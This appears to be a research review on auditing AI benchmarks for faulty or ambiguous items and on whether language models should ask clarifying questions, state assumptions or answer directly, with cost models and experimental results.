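*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses a simpler version of the formula, the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty. The paper shows that the Rasch model follows from an assumption behind many leaderboards, that an AI model's total score contains all the information its results give about its ability. If this assumption holds, AI models that pass one item should also tend to pass the others and have higher total scores. An item with negative correlations breaks this pattern, so it may be faulty or test a different skill from the rest of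 the benchmark.

They used the results of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard. For each benchmark, a reviewer with relevant expertise checked the 50 items whose correlations with the other items were most suspicious. On one benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed, the highest rate of the nine. The method also led the reviewer of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 16 faulty questions that people had missed in an earlier revision.

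The 84% is hard to interpret because the reviewers didn't also check 50 random items from each benchmark for comparison. Faults can be common even among unselected items. When Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

A stronger test used 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which the earlier revision had identified as invalid. For the same number of questions reviewed, the correlation measures found more of the 88 than two simpler methods did. None of the measures found them all, and each found some that the others missed.

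Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the full formula to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. After dropping items that gave them too little to compare, mostly because the models all gave the same answer, they had 19,164 left. They fitted the formula to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and flagged the item if

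Δ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1) > 0.

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the formula makes the observed passes and failures more probable. A positive Δ therefore means that the results fit better if strong models tend to reject the key.

The test flagged 874 items, of which 81% had either a wrong label or no single best answer. Only 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items had these faults, but that is still roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged. The test therefore caught only a little over half of the faulty items.

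Both percentages rely on verdicts by GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. A mistake common to strong models could therefore affect both the flag and the verdict. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the remaining models may share its mistakes. Land and Bikel also checked the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 identified many faults but sometimes defended a key when another answer was also acceptable.

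The 81% also mostly reflects one kind of item. Of the 874 flagged items, 842 came from four benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. The other 32 came from the three benchmarks of ordinary multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

Evaluators can get similar results without fitting a formula. When the researchers ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models failed them, 79% of the top 874 were faulty, almost as many as with the formula. The formula did better at the top of the list. Excluding items with no single best answer, 98% of its first 100 items had wrong labels, compared with 89% for the simple count. With only seven models, the formula's figure fell to 71%, slightly below the simple count's 75%.

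Variety among the models matters too, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### Why a flag doesn't reveal the cause

These methods use only passes and failures, so a wrong answer key and an ambiguous question can produce the same pattern. Land and Bikel's test flagged one GSM8K problem of each kind. In the problem with the wrong key, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150.

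In the second problem, someone hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer key is $75, based on $30 for each of the last two hours. Most models, including all the strongest reasoning models, doubled the price each hour and answered $105. The first problem needs a new key, while the second needs clearer wording or a key that accepts both answers.

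Looking at the models' answers as well as their scores wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the question. The strong models agreed on $105, just as they might if $75 were simply a mistake.

Statistical checks can also flag sound items. They flagged six questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even though experts had validated the answer keys. The weak models seem to have guessed, and so sometimes answered correctly, while the strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel assumed these six keys were correct without rechecking them, so some may be wrong.

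Weak models can pass an item because they misunderstand the prompt. One item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether a model avoids negative stereotypes. It asks for a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology business. Models that wrote about an actual bird did better than models that understood the slang. Truong and colleagues list the question as ambiguous, but it also calls the character a "crafty sheila", which makes the intended meaning fairly clear.

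*BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, found that questions with writing errors were harder than others and better at separating strong models from weak ones. This may be because strong models are better at guessing what the author meant. An audit for items that strong models fail would miss these questions.

Comparing models does not reveal a faulty item that every model passes, which can happen when the models all read an ambiguous question as its author did or share the author's factual error. Audits of failed answers also miss these items.

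Items that every model fails are easier to spot, although the formula can't use them because the models don't differ on them. Land and Bikel found 27 items that every general-purpose model failed, and checked them by hand. They judged 22 to have wrong labels and five to have no single best answer. For example, one answer key had a one-sentence summary of how to make escargot marked as better than a full recipe. All 27 items asked for the best of several responses, so the result may not apply to difficult exams, where every model may fail a sound question.

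### Replacing the wrong options

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried to find flawed questions using only three small models. They replaced the wrong options in 4,000 multiple-choice questions with unrelated city names, which should make the right answer obvious, and measured the probability each model gave each option. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. The questions that models still got wrong were candidates for review.

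Of the 30 candidates, 21 failed because of the method. Fifteen asked for an exception or something untrue, so a random city was also a correct answer, and in six others the city happened to be plausible. The remaining nine had possible faults, including three wrong answer keys and three stories with several reasonable endings.

To estimate how many flawed questions the method missed, Song and Park compared its flags with expert reviews of 373 questions. The experts had found nine flawed questions, and the method flagged two of them, a recall of 0.22. Adding a language model that looked for unclear wording raised recall to 0.44, but only four of the 11 questions it then flagged were flawed. These figures are rough because there were only nine known flawed questions.

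Replacing the options can also hide ambiguity. Suppose the question is "What does Billy Preston play?" and the options include piano, for the musician, and basketball, for the athlete. If the keyed answer is piano, the method replaces basketball with a city, which removes the second right answer.

### Testing one model by fixing the reading

An evaluator with only one model can ask it the same question many times. If the answers vary, the question may have several readings, or the model may lack the knowledge to answer it. A question can still be ambiguous when the answers agree. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often stick to one reading of an underspecified question, and that the models' measured uncertainty was lower on such questions than on questions they got wrong.

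To tell whether a model's answers vary because of ambiguity or ignorance, the evaluator can reword the question so that it has only one reading and ask it again. If the answers to "What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026?" vary, but those to "What date is 60 days after 1 May 2026?" do not, the variation came from the date format. If the answers to the reworded question still vary, the model also does the arithmetic inconsistently.

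Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this test into a measurement. A language model writes several clarifications of a question x, each fixing one reading. The model under test then answers each clarified version ten times, and another prompt groups answers that mean the same thing. The variation in the pooled answers has two parts:

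H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

Y is the answer and C is the clarification, which fixes one reading of the question. H is entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer is always the same and 1 bit if two answers each appear half the time. The term I is how much the entropy falls when the reading is fixed, so it measures ambiguity. The last term is the average entropy that remains, which Hou and colleagues attribute mainly to gaps in the model's knowledge.

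The table applies the formula to the date question, assuming the two starting dates are equally likely.

| Answers after fixing the starting date | Total | Due to ambiguity | Left after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 March for 5 January, always 30 June for 1 May | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The same dates 80% of the time, otherwise one day late | 1.72 bits | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |

If the original question had said "1 May 2026", it would have only one reading. A model that answered 30 June half the time and 1 July the other half would then have 1 bit of uncertainty, none of it due to ambiguity.

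Because the answers come from the clarified questions, the method can detect ambiguity even when a model always answers "30 June" to the original. But it can't detect a reading that is missing from the clarifications.

Hou and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question gets a higher score than a random clear one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect method gives 100%.

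| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variation in answers to the original question | 54.9% |
| Ambiguity term, clarifications by GPT-4 | 71.7% |
| Ambiguity term, clarifications from the dataset | 89.8% |

The last figure suggests that finding a question's possible readings is the hardest step. It also overstates how well the method works, because the same annotations supplied those clarifications and determined which questions counted as ambiguous. As a further check, Hou and colleagues reran the test on questions they had already clarified, and the ambiguity term fell sharply.

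Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* two ways a model's answers can mislead. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same guess for two readings, which hides the ambiguity. Or it may answer differently when a clarification changes only the wording, which makes an unambiguous question look ambiguous. They propose measuring the variety of readings without asking for answers. On three benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC only from 60.9% to 63.3%, but needed 4 to 26 times less generated text.

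When checking an answer key, ambiguity matters only if the different readings of a question have different answers. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which could mean the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, the ambiguity doesn't affect the grade, though it may matter later in a conversation.

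### CircleClar and what a model knows

A model may know only one of several right answers to a question. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" can refer to the 1967 film, with Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 film, with Scarlett Johansson. Tang and colleagues use "world ambiguity" for the number of right answers in W(x), which is two here. "Model ambiguity" is the number of those answers that a particular model can give, which form a subset of W(x) called M(x). A model that knows only the 2016 cast has M(x) = {Scarlett Johansson}.

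Their method, CircleClar, estimates M(x) by going from an answer to a clarified question and back.

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be right under some reasonable reading of the question.
2. Combine the lists and merge answers that mean the same thing.
3. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer is right, without including the answer in the question. For Holloway, the rewrite might specify the 1967 film.
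4. Ask the model each rewritten question ten times, without showing it the answer it started from.
5. Keep the answer if it is the most common response, with no tie, and makes up at least 60% of the responses.

If the model's list also includes an actor from neither film, the model probably won't return to that name reliably, so the last step will remove it. But if the model is consistently wrong about who voiced the snake in 1967, the wrong name can stay on the list. The method also misses any answer the model didn't produce in the first step.

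To test CircleClar, the researchers asked each model versions of the questions that people had clarified, and counted an answer as known if the model gave it at least nine times in ten. They used 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA, after correcting faults in the original annotations. One original AmbigQA annotation, for instance, marked "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, although the question simply asks for two facts.

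The table compares CircleClar with an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' method and with a single request for a list of answers. Precision and recall measure how well each method's answers match M(x).

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | CircleClar | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Hou and colleagues' method | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Single list | 60.3% | 74.6% |
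| GPT-5.5 | CircleClar | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hou and colleagues' method | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Single list | 79.2% | 68.6% |

CircleClar removed many wrong answers from GPT-5.4-mini's list without lowering recall. It did little for GPT-5.5, whose single list was already about as good. Hou and colleagues' method found more of GPT-5.5's answers, but it had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its cutoff separately for each model and dataset. CircleClar had the highest F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

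### Blame when a model knows only one reading

Suppose the answer key contains only Sterling Holloway, and a model answers "Scarlett Johansson". That answer is right for the 2016 film, so the failing grade is an error in the benchmark.

The evaluator can then ask who voiced the snake in the 1967 film. If the model answers Holloway, it could have given both answers the first time instead of choosing one reading without saying so. If it gives a wrong name, that second response is a model error. The first response is still correct, but the model couldn't have given the 1967 answer as well.

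Limited knowledge doesn't always justify an answer that leaves its interpretation unstated. A model that can list only the 2016 cast can still write "in the 2016 film". It may also be able to identify both films without being able to list both casts. M(x) excludes interpretations that a model can identify but can't answer, so a question about which film the user meant may still have been appropriate when M(x) contains only one answer.

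Evaluators should also be careful about penalising varied answers, because this can favour a model that knows less. A model that knows both films may alternate between Holloway and Johansson, while one that knows only the 2016 film always answers Johansson.

### Predicting errors with and without ambiguity labels

Developers often use a model's uncertainty to predict which of its answers are wrong, so that a system can withhold them. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that this works less well on ambiguous questions. The error rate rose sharply with uncertainty on clear questions but changed little on ambiguous ones.

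They then tested whether information about ambiguity improved the predictions. In one version, they trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions. The system either chose between the two using a dataset's ambiguity label or blended them using another model's estimate of how likely the question was to be ambiguous.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA and TriviaQA. A score of 0 means the system chooses which answers to withhold no better than at random, and 1 means it withholds all the wrong ones first. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and mutual information measures how much the model's answers change when the prompt includes its earlier ones.

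| Dataset and uncertainty measure | No ambiguity information | Dataset label | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Ambiguity information helped most when the system had only one uncertainty measure. With all six, the gains were at most 0.02.

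The estimates often helped more than the labels, even though they were poor at identifying ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 73% on AmbigQA and 62% on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the model that made the estimates also used other signs of uncertainty, so its estimates may also reflect difficulty. The last row supports this explanation, since the label made the prediction slightly worse and the estimate greatly improved it. TriviaQA's labels came from a language model that classified questions as underspecified, so labeling mistakes could also explain part of the difference.

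One of the paper's examples raises the same doubt. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The estimated chance of an error was 74% using semantic entropy alone, and 0% after a different adjustment for ambiguity. But the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

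The labels helped most on a set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, where scores rose above 0.94. The answer key accepted both yes and no for the questions labelled ambiguous, so the model could hardly fail them. One could therefore tell from the label which answers would pass, even if the model knew nothing about the subject.

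## Whether a model should ask, state its assumption or give every answer

A model that detects two readings of a question can respond in different ways. It can respond to "What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026?" in five ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Silent answer | 30 June |
| Stated assumption | 30 June, taking the date as 1 May |
| Answer for each reading | 6 March if you mean 5 January, 30 June if you mean 1 May |
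| Clarifying question | Do you mean 5 January or 1 May? |
| Declining | I can't answer without knowing which date you mean. |

Answering without stating the assumption is shortest, and it does no harm if the missing detail doesn't matter or the conversation has already supplied it. Otherwise, stating the assumption is safer and takes only a few more words.

If the model answers every reading of a question, the user doesn't need to reply. This works well for the date question, which has only two short answers, but less well for the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund, where two plans, two options, two periods and two ways of investing would produce 16 figures.

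Su and Cardie argue that a model should ask for clarification. In their view, a model that gives its best guess makes a hidden assumption about what the user wants, and any error can carry over into later decisions. They also accept a response that declines to answer until the user provides more information.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer*, want models to ask when a question is ambiguous and to decline when they don't know the facts. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" could refer to Merry Clayton, who sang on the recording, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. Asking which performance the user means would settle the ambiguity, but it wouldn't help a model that knows neither name.

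Yadav and colleagues say a financial assistant should first use what it knows about the investor. If a material detail is still unclear, it should state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives, for example by labelling the returns of both plans. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data can't provide one.

### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It tells a model to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web. It should usually attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve the answer, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

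The document applies this guidance to specific requests.

| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless earlier conversations show which one the user supports |
| Translate some code and output only code | Translate it without asking where it will run |
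| What the pill in a blurry photo is for | Ask for the name of the medication |
| Book a business trip to London | Confirm the dates, budget and other details before booking |

OpenAI treats asking a clarifying question about Rochester as a violation, but it also treats guessing which Giants the user means as one. In the coding example, the recommended response includes a comment that the code is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. A model can therefore state an assumption even when the user asks only for code.

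The guideline's title has changed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, quotes a later one that begins "State assumptions". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two further updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both included unspecified small edits, but OpenAI announced no change to this guideline.

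Current models don't always meet these goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. OpenAI also lets context override guidelines of this kind, even without an explicit instruction, so a test that asks for a single short answer may give a model a good reason not to ask a question.

### When a question is worth asking

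A simple calculation can compare the options. Suppose the likeliest reading has probability p, and answering the wrong reading costs the user L. A silent guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. A clarifying question costs c every time, but it removes the risk if the user's reply settles the reading. The model should therefore ask rather than guess when

c < (1 − p)L.

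If the model states its assumption, the user can correct it when it is wrong, with a loss of k. Only users who meant another reading incur this loss, so the expected loss is (1 − p)k. The table uses p = 0.7, L = 10, c = 2 and k = 4.

| Response | Expected cost | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | (1 − p)L | 3 |
| Clarifying question | c | 2 |
| Stated assumption | (1 − p)k | 1.2 |

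Stating the assumption is better than asking, and asking is better than guessing. Giving an answer for each reading would be better still if the penalty for making the user read the extra text were less than 1.2, as it probably would be for two dates.

With these values, the model should state its assumption if p is above 0.5 and ask if p is below 0.5. This may explain why OpenAI gives different advice about Rochester and the Giants. Most people who ask about colleges in Rochester may mean the city in New York, while "the Giants" could easily be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. The cost of correction matters more for the London trip, because once the assistant has bought the wrong flights, correcting the mistake may cost as much as the mistake itself. The assistant should therefore check first.

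A stated assumption helps only if the user notices it. If a share r of the users who meant another reading notice the mistake, the expected cost becomes

(1 − p)(rk + (1 − r)L).

In the example, stating the assumption is better than asking only if more than about 56% of those users notice it. Too few might notice a short note at the end of a long answer.

The model also has to know the answer once the user has replied. Suppose it answers a clear question correctly with probability q, whichever reading the user meant. It should then ask rather than guess when

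c < q(1 − p)L.

If q is 0.5, the right-hand side in the example falls from 3 to 1.5, so a question that costs 2 is no longer worth asking.

Baan and colleagues tested models on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, first in the original wording and then with a clarified version of each ambiguous question. Clarification raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. They concluded that some models lacked the facts to make use of the clearer wording.

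Only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, so the gain per ambiguous question was about 16 percentage points for Gemini and one point for Qwen. Asking Gemini's users for clarification would therefore be worthwhile only if being asked were less than about a sixth as bad as getting a wrong answer. For Qwen, the threshold is about a hundredth. The researchers chose the intended reading at random, so the benefit could be smaller for real users, who may usually mean the most common reading.

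### The value of information

The rule for asking is a simple case of calculating the value of information, which is how much new information is expected to improve a decision. In the example, a reply that settles which reading is meant is worth (1 − p)L, or 3, before subtracting the burden of asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace the idea to work by Howard in 1966 and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

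Their method, REVOIR, applies the idea to conversations with a language model.

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a weight.
2. It writes several clarifying questions and simulates the user's replies.
3. It estimates how good its response would be after each reply, and how good a response would be now. If the user can correct a response, the second estimate includes the benefit of that correction.
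4. It asks only if asking still has the higher value after subtracting the costs.

This differs from asking until the model is fairly sure what the user means. For "Does the date 60 days after 05/01/2026 fall in 2026?", asking about the date format would remove the uncertainty but wouldn't change the answer, so asking has no value. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous questions, methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

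Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated food preferences. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about half of the person's preferences, almost the same share as a system that always asked. It asked only about an eleventh as many questions.

When Llama 3.1 8B used REVOIR, letting users correct answers reduced the total number of questions and corrections, because the model could often answer and wait for a correction instead of asking first. The total rose for all the other methods. This agrees with the example above, where stating an assumption is better than asking a question because the user can easily correct it.

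The researchers set the penalties in these experiments, and a language model played the user. In the test on ambiguous questions, a message carried no penalty if it stayed within a word limit (100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user in the main comparison), but real people may find even a short question annoying. Human annotators checked 89 of the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer and agreed with 72. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

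Both REVOIR and the simpler rule depend on good estimates of what the user might mean. If a model estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.7, it calculates an average penalty of 1 for a silent guess and won't ask a question that has a penalty of 2. The actual average penalty for the guess is 3. The same problem occurs if the model's estimates leave out the reading that the user intended.

### How often models ask

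Su and Cardie compared how well models recognise ambiguity with how they respond to it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models typically did so more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

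Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", but the experiment may exaggerate the gap. Several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct labels may reflect a general tendency to choose that label. The prompt in the other test told models to answer directly, which discouraged clarifying questions. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

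Models asked users clarifying questions even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages may have made a question look answerable without showing which reading the user meant. An assistant that searches the web could have the same problem, because finding a good source for one reading doesn't rule out the others.

Baan and colleagues found that, by default, six other models also rarely asked for clarification or declined to answer. They then had each model produce ten answers to a question, read them, and decide whether to answer, ask or decline. The model was supposed to decline if the answers disagreed about facts, and to ask if they came from different readings of the question.

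With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to between 68.4% and 69.8%, depending on the prompt. A simpler prompt, which let the model ask or decline but didn't show it the ten answers, raised accuracy to 67.4%. These scores leave out questions that the model declined, so they don't measure how many more questions it could answer. The models still had trouble deciding whether to ask or decline.

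More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with a standard prompt that let it ask questions. Above the low setting, it asked very few, and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

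### How current models handle vague financial data

The fund studies by Yadav and colleagues include newer models. When the lookup tool returned a single vaguely named figure, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B gave 96 wrong answers out of 126, the same 96 that appear in the test of AI judges. When the tool instead returned several clearly labelled figures, including the right one, they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126.

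The researchers repeated the single-figure test on five other models, including two newer commercial ones. Each model answered every question three times in each wording. The last column includes four more questions for which the single figure was correct.

| Model | Wrong (of 126) | Pointed out the gap or asked (of 126) | Asked (of 162) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three models combined | 96 | 18 | 1 |
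| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 88 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 | 12 | 0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 113 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 106 | 16 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the clear exception. Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as badly as the original models, so the failures aren't limited to old or small models.

Unlike the labelled data, the single figure had a vague name and came without the right figure. To separate these effects, Yadav and colleagues gave the three small models the same single figure with an accurate name. When the figure belonged to a different company, fund, plan or method, the number of mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When it measured something close to what the user wanted, the number fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. The overall improvement was uncertain, but the results suggest that accurate names help most when the mismatch is obvious.

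In another experiment, researchers gave eleven current models the returns of both the Direct and Regular plans, clearly labelled. Some questions did not specify the plan, and others did not specify whether the investor had paid a lump sum or monthly amounts. Two models classified the answers, and the researchers counted only those that both classified the same way. In 149 of the 713 answers that stated a return, the model chose a plan or way of investing without saying so. Five of the eleven models gave 140 of those 149 answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did so in the counted answers.

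The order of the columns influenced which plan came first in the answer. Of 145 answers that gave both plans' returns, 130 started with the plan in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. The answers still labelled both returns, and the study didn't test whether readers pay more attention to the first one. But for one model, Grok 4.7, the order seemed to affect the content too. Eight of its 10 answers described Regular as "the standard plan" when Regular was in the first column, and none did when it was in the second.

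In 81 of the counted answers, models chose a way of investing without saying so, and every time they assumed a lump sum, although the user had written about investing "since 2021". That wording gives no reason to assume a lump sum, though it doesn't prove that the user invested every month.

Sometimes a model can avoid both guessing and asking by looking up the missing fact. Yadav and colleagues gave models access to an investor's profile and asked how much the investor would receive, or owe in tax, after selling. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts they needed without a reminder and answered correctly in all 20 runs.

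The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had failed earlier trials. It fetched the decisive fact in only 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description mentioned it, but in all 10 when the tool or a checklist required it. When the researchers removed the investor's country of residence from the profile, the model assumed in all 20 runs that the investor lived in India and never said that the country was missing.

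A model that looked up a fact didn't always use it. In all 15 runs of another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the investor lived abroad, but in 14 it repeated a tool's figure for someone living in India. Evaluators therefore need to check the final answer as well as the record of what the model looked up.

### The cost of asking too often

Yadav and colleagues also tested a prompt that told a model to answer only after comparing what the user wanted with what each data field measured. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The table shows its answers to 53 items with a single vague figure.

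| Result | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 | 9 |
| Questions to the user | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct answers | 11 | 0 |

The check prevented most wrong answers, mainly by making the model ask. It also stopped the model from giving plainly correct answers, even when the figure was the one the user wanted. When the data was clearly labelled and no question was necessary, the model still asked in 21 of 53 cases, and it gave about as many wrong answers as before (9, compared with 8).

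Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how heavily an unnecessary question is penalised relative to a wrong answer. Yadav and colleagues combined the vague and labelled items and compared three policies: answering without the check, using the check, and always asking. The check was best only when the penalty for an unnecessary question was about 50% to 100% of the penalty for a wrong answer. Always asking was better below that range, and answering without the check was better above it.

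In the earlier example, the penalty is 2 for asking a question and 10 for a wrong reading. At that ratio, always asking would have been better than using the check. A better check would let the model answer when the data match the question, but the researchers haven't tested one.

Too many questions can also make users less careful. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that a user who has to confirm every trivial action may start approving requests automatically. That user could then overlook a question that matters.

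### What users prefer

The evidence on users' preferences is mostly indirect. OpenAI reports in its release notes that it shortened some models' default thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant and linked the change to user feedback. These reports suggest that people dislike delays and unnecessary caveats, but they don't show whether people would rather answer a clarifying question or read a stated assumption.

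Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask because training rewards responses that human raters find helpful, and raters may prefer an immediate answer. They didn't test this explanation. Even if it is right, a rater who sees only one response may not notice that the model misunderstood the request, so the rating may not reflect what the user would prefer after acting on the answer.

Product design can also change which response is best. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan at the start of a response, so the user can correct the plan while the model is still working. If the plan includes the model's assumptions, the user can correct them with less effort, which lowers k and makes a question less necessary.

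A direct test would give people different kinds of response to the same ambiguous requests, then measure how long they take and whether they get what they need. It should also record how many people notice a wrong assumption.

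## Scoring clarifying questions and stated assumptions

A model that asks a sensible question can still lose marks for it, because most tests end after one response. The question contains no answer, so the grader marks it wrong. Suppose the key for "What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026?" is 30 June, and the model considers both date orders equally likely. Its expected scores are

guess: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½,

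ask: 0.

### Why single-turn tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit.

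A third grade such as SimpleQA's "not attempted" separates declining from being wrong. It changes the best policy only if a wrong answer also scores less than no attempt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no attempt earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − k(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only when

p > k / (k + 1).

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets k, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 4, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. With this penalty, guessing the date scores ½ − 4 × ½ = −1.5 on average, and asking scores 0. The study applied the penalty after the systems had answered, without telling them about it, to measure how they normally behave. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty so that a model can adjust when it answers.

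Even when a test penalizes wrong answers, a useful clarifying question scores no higher than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues' definition of an error also excludes questions that don't state their intended meaning. To measure whether asking helps, a test has to include replies to the model's questions.

### Tests that let the model ask

An interactive test usually works as follows.

1. Choose a complete task that the model can do, and keep the original answer key.
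2. Remove a detail from the task.
3. Check that removing it changes the result.
4. Give the model the incomplete task and a way to ask questions.
5. Have a simulated user, either a language model or a script, reply from the complete task.
6. Grade the final result with the original key and count the questions.
7. For comparison, run the complete task, and also the incomplete one without allowing questions.

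*LHAW* used this method to make 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks for AI agents. For the third step, agents attempted each incomplete task several times. Of the 233 candidates from the office-work benchmark, agents always failed 146, sometimes succeeded at 54 and always succeeded at 15. *LHAW* discarded the other 18 because they had become different tasks. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" is still a complete request without the age range.

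Trials are better evidence of which details matter than a model's opinion, but they can mislead. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time without a detail will fail three trials in a row about a third of the time.

The table shows results for 100 incomplete tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
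|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

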